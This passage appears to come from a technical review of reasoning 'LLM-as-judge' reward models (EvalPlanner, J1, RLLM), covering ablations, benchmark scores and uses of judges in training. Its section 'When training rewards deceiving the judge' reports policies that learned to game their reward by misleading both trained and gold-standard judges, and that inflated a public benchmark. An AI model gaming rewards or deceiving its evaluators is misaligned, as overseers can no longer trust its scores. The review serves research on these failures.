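| Scores instead of a verdict | 59.7 | 85.8 | 72.3 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Scores and a verdict | 59.3 | 85.1 | 71.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Penalty for a wrong verdict | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Reward for correct format | 58.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Plan-then-execute prompt | 58.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| No KL penalty | 59.4 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
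| Entropy bonus | 58.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best, and that adding penalties or format rewards makes the judge marginally worse. The penalty itself may not be what made the judge worse, though, because GRPO cancels its effect by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a wrong verdict earns −1 instead of 0. The rewards in the earlier example become 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so the advantages are still +0.82 and −1.22. They would be the same for a penalty of any size.

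If every trace ends in a right or a wrong verdict, the first and fourth rows describe the same training. The training would differ if traces with no readable verdict earned a third reward value, or if the team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yet the two rows' scores differ by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. If the training was the same, those gaps roughly measure how much scores vary between runs, and most of the other differences in the table are no larger. The consistency reward's 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench is close to this range. Its effect on PPE Correctness is more convincing, because that benchmark has about 12,700 pairs and its scores differ little between rows.

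The entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output, is the most likely to have done harm. It lowered all five scores, and the judge's traces became longer and more repetitive.

The plan-then-execute prompt imitates EvalPlanner. It averaged 62.2 over the five benchmarks, with all of PPE included, compared with 61.8 for the standard prompt, which doesn't prescribe a structure for the reasoning. A separate plan seems unnecessary with GRPO at this size. This is the closest thing to the comparison missing from the EvalPlanner paper, although it doesn't directly test DPO or larger judges.

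### What the judge writes

The traces of J1 judges contain much of what EvalPlanner put in its plans. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the judges set criteria to suit the instruction, work out reference answers, correct their first assessments and give feedback on poor answers. In one of their examples, a subset-sum problem whose answer is 105, the judge states its criteria, works out the answer and rechecks its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reference answer is the most useful step for a problem like this, because a judge that has reached 105 can quickly reject an answer that gives a different number.

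The standard training prompt tells the judge to include its evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer", so not all of these habits came from reinforcement learning alone. The prompt on the conference poster lacks this sentence, so the instruction may not apply to every J1 model. Training may have made the judge better at following these directions, or more selective about when to write a reference answer.

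Rechecking is the more interesting habit because the prompt doesn't ask for it. But the seed models may already have done it to some extent, especially Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. Measuring what training added would require counting how often each seed model rechecks its work under the same prompt.

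## What the scores show, and what happens when such judges train other models

A stronger starting model makes a better judge even without training as a judge, so the fairest comparisons keep the starting model the same. The table does this for judges with 70 billion parameters. Saha and colleagues report the Llama 3.1 scores, and Whitehouse and colleagues report the Llama 3.3 scores. The table uses a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator built on Llama 3.1, so its RewardBench score differs from the 88.3 in the 2024 paper.

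| Benchmark | Llama 3.1, untrained | Self-Taught Evaluator (3.1) | EvalPlanner (3.1) | Llama 3.3, untrained | EvalPlanner (3.3) | J1 (3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | – | – | 66.9 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

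EvalPlanner clearly beats its predecessor, the Self-Taught Evaluator, on three of the four benchmarks they share. The exception is JudgeBench, where EvalPlanner judges only two more of the 350 pairs correctly than Llama 3.1 without judge training, and the Self-Taught Evaluator does slightly worse than Llama 3.1.

The two methods also trained on different data, because EvalPlanner added pairs of maths solutions. These pairs probably explain part of its gain in RewardBench's Reasoning category, from 88.4 to 95.5. They are less likely to explain its lead on FollowBenchEval, which tests constraints such as word limits. That lead holds whether the instruction has one constraint or five.

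Much of EvalPlanner's improvement on RM-Bench comes from the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Untrained Llama 3.3 scores 77.5 on the easy comparisons but only 64.8 on the hard ones. EvalPlanner raises the easy score by less than four points and the hard score by almost 20, to 84.3, so formatting misleads the trained judge much less often.

J1 and EvalPlanner use the same training pairs as well as the same starting model, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. J1 averages 75.0 over the five benchmarks, against 73.2 for EvalPlanner and 64.3 for the untrained model, so EvalPlanner had already achieved most of the improvement. J1's leads of 3.9 points on FollowBenchEval (eight of 205 pairs) and 3.4 points on JudgeBench (12 pairs) each rest on too few pairs to be convincing alone. J1's judge could also write up to 4,096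 tokens, twice EvalPlanner's limit.

J1's lead on PPE is the most reliable because that benchmark is so large. Most of the lead comes from the part with checkable answers, where J1 scores 72.9 and EvalPlanner 70.2. On the part that measures agreement with human votes, the untrained model scores 65.9, EvalPlanner 65.6, and J1 about 66.3, as calculated from its two published PPE figures. At this model size, training on synthetic pairs made the judges better at spotting correct answers but hardly changed how often they agreed with people.

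J1's advantage is larger at 8 billion parameters, where it averages 61.9 against EvalPlanner's 56.2 and leads on all five benchmarks. This is partly because EvalPlanner worked less well on the small model, which scored slightly lower on PPE and JudgeBench after training than before.

### How much the written reasoning adds

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on J1's data, starting from the same 8B model. It averaged 66.6 over the five benchmarks, compared with 69.2 for J1. These averages are not comparable with the 61.9 above, apparently because the judge doesn't have to be right in both answer orders. The published table seems to have two columns swapped, since J1's usual RM-Bench score of 73.4 appears under JudgeBench. With the columns corrected, J1's largest lead is 7.4 points on JudgeBench, and the scalar model is slightly ahead on RM-Bench.

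Written reasoning therefore helped, but less than the comparisons with untrained models suggest. With the same correction, the scalar model beats EvalPlanner's 8B judge on PPE (57.5 to 54.3) and RM-Bench (74.0 to 68.1), but trails it by 0.4 points on RewardBench. For a small judge, learning to reason from stored traces may have been no better than learning to output a number.

### The record claims

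EvalPlanner's 93.9 was a record for generative reward models on RewardBench in 2025. The next two, LMUnit and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, scored 93.4 and 93.3. At this level the standard error from the choice of test pairs is about half a point, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. EvalPlanner's small amount of training data is more impressive. It used 22,000 synthetic pairs, while Skywork-Critic used 80,000. Skywork-Critic beat the version of EvalPlanner that also started from Llama 3.1 70B on JudgeBench, 57.1 to 50.9, but lost to it on RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval.

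Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1's 32B multitask judge outperformed all previous methods on RewardBench, with a score of 93.6. Their RewardBench table omits EvalPlanner, which had scored 93.9 and 93.8. They also used RewardBench accuracy to choose which trained models to report, which tends to raise the chosen model's score on that benchmark. Saha and colleagues chose their EvalPlanner models using a separate set of 300 WildChat and MATH examples.

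The same judge beat both OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval. But its starting model, Qwen3-32B, already beat o3 on all three before J1 training. Qwen3-32B's average score was 77.3, compared with 77.4 for o3 and 78.4 for DeepSeek-R1. J1 training raised that average to 80.8, which is a useful gain, but most of the judge's ability to match o3 came from Qwen3-32B.

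The clearest improvement was on PPE's checkable questions, where the score rose from 66.5 to 76.8. Some of this gain may come from learning to reach a verdict within the 4,096-token limit. Qwen3 can write very long traces, and any that ran past the limit would have ended without a verdict. This could explain why untrained Qwen3-32B scored 12 points higher than Llama 3.3 on the maths questions but almost eight points lower on graduate-level science, an odd result for a model built to reason.

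These records all date from 2025, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in the first half of that year. Neither paper reports scores on the harder RewardBench 2. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the best publicly available reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B scalar model.

### Using J1-style judges to train a model

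A benchmark score measures how well a judge evaluates a fixed set of answers. When a judge is used to train another model, it has to score answers from a model that keeps changing in whatever direction earns more reward. Saha and colleagues left this use to future work, and Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges only on benchmarks.

Aggarwal and colleagues studied the question. The team includes six of J1's seven authors, all except Wang. Their method, RLLM, uses a language model as the reward model and has two stages.

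1. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B marks each solution right or wrong. The team then trains a judge from Qwen3-32B with J1's method. The judge reads one solution, reasons about it and scores it, and earns a reward of 1 if its score matches the mark.
2. The judge's scores become the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems. The model that learns from these rewards is called the policy.

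The team compared this judge with scalar reward models and Math-Verify, a rule-based program that checks a final answer against a reference answer. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems and its accuracy on a set of physics problems.

| Source of the reward | Sees a reference answer | Competition maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
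| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar, 8B) | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (scalar, 7B) | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, J1-trained judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | Yes | 41.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, J1-trained judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

The reasoning judges beat the scalar models by a wide margin. Their size only partly explains the gap, because Qwen3-1.7B judging its own solutions reached 38.8, more than any of the 7B and 8B scalar models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge reached only 35.7, so a judge also has to reason well. Skywork-Reward-V2 led RewardBench 2 but added less than a point to the policy's maths score. Malik and colleagues had already found that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good trained model.

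The comparison with Math-Verify favors the J1 judge because the team chose training problems with answers, such as complicated formulas, that a rule-based program can't reliably check. A reasoning judge is most useful for problems like these. On problems with simple answers, training with Math-Verify reached 39.6, while training with the J1 judge reached 40.9 with the reference answer and 41.2 without it.

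J1 training itself added only about 1.5 points without reference answers and 2.1 with them. In each case, one contest, HMMT 2024, accounted for 1.3 of those points. Without reference answers, the policy averaged 45.9 over the other four contests with the J1-trained judge and 45.7 with the untrained one. The extra benefit of J1 training is therefore not well supported, although the benefit of using a strong reasoning judge is.

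That extra benefit also depended on which model's solutions the judge had trained on. Judges trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B improved on held-out solutions of the same kind. But when they served as reward models for Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 it reached with the untrained judge. The original J1 judges trained on a fixed set of answers from other models, so they might need retraining on a policy's own answers before they could train that policy well.

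Judge size also mattered. J1 training raised the 32B judge's accuracy on the policy's solutions by about 10 points but barely improved a 1.7B judge's. The policy scored 37.8 with the trained 1.7B judge as its reward model, a point lower than with the untrained version.

### When training rewards deceiving the judge

Maths problems have right answers, so researchers can test whether a policy has improved. For open-ended requests, they usually rely on another judge model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on training for such requests. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge, whose scores count as correct by definition. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The smaller judges then trained policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies'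 answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges, which output only a score, came to earn nearly the maximum from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed. This is reward hacking, a familiar failure in which a model exploits flaws in the reward without doing the task better. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

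When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The team read the outputs and found that a policy had learned to get high scores by misleading both the smaller judge and the gold judge. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to guard against this tactic did not help.

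The deception also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 judges, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 and just below o3. Policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower. A separate run with a pairwise judge, the format J1 mainly uses, also produced a deceptive policy, which came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

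Accuracy on fixed answers was a poor predictor of these results. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Giving the 14B judge scoring criteria written by the gold judge raised its score to 89.7, the highest of all the pointwise judges, but policies still learned to exploit it.

### What this means for J1

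Liu and colleagues cite J1 but did not test it. Their closest experiment compared their standard reasoning judges, which learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before GRPO, with judges trained by GRPO alone, as J1 is. The GRPO-only judges agreed with the gold judge a little less, scoring 85.1 against 85.9 for the 4B model and 86.0 against 89.3 for the 8B model. The difference was much larger when the judges trained policies. Policies trained with the GRPO-only judges scored well with those judges but poorly with the gold judge, much like policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

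Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. In their results, it did produce policies with higher gold scores, but those scores came at least partly from deception. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge probably shares its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one will also fool the other. A GRPO-only judge may have different weaknesses, and exploiting those would not raise the gold score. The experiment doesn't show which kind of judge would lead to answers that human readers would consider better.

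Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges whose reasoning traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and the policies trained with the shorter-reasoning judges got lower gold scores. J1's 8B pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and its pointwise judge at 300 to 400. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it gives no reason to expect J1 to be unusually resistant.

The two studies reach such different results partly because RLLM's setting was more favourable. Its main experiments used maths problems, and the tests checked final answers, so deceiving the judge would not have raised the reported accuracy. Its judge was almost 20 times the size of the policy and had trained on the policy's own solutions. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges and policies were of similar size, and the judges had trained on answers from other models. Their policies also trained for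 up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, compared with at most 1,000 steps and a batch size of 32 in RLLM. Deceptive strategies that take a long time to discover may not have had time to appear in RLLM.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a smaller test on open-ended requests, using 1,000 WildChat prompts and an untrained Qwen3-1.7B that judged its own answers. The resulting policy matched or beat policies trained with scalar reward models on most measures. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners, and GPT-4.1 is the judge that Liu and colleagues' policies deceived. Without human readers or another independent check, these wins are weak evidence of better writing.

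### Expert judgment and social bias

In EvalPlanner's and J1's training pairs, the worse answer either responds to a different instruction or gets a maths problem wrong. Experts often have to choose between two relevant proposals with no obvious errors, and neither paper tests whether the judges' skill carries over to such choices. These choices are hard for general-purpose models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

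Neither EvalPlanner nor J1 tests for social bias, such as a verdict that depends on the dialect of an answer or the social group of the people it describes. In EvalPlanner's impact statement, Saha and colleagues warn that their synthetic data comes from Llama models, which can reflect stereotypes and biases in their own training data. A biased trace that ends in the right verdict earns the same reward as a fair one, and a judge trained this way could pass the bias on to other models it trains. As with position bias, a test could change only the dialect or the group mentioned and count how often the verdict flips.
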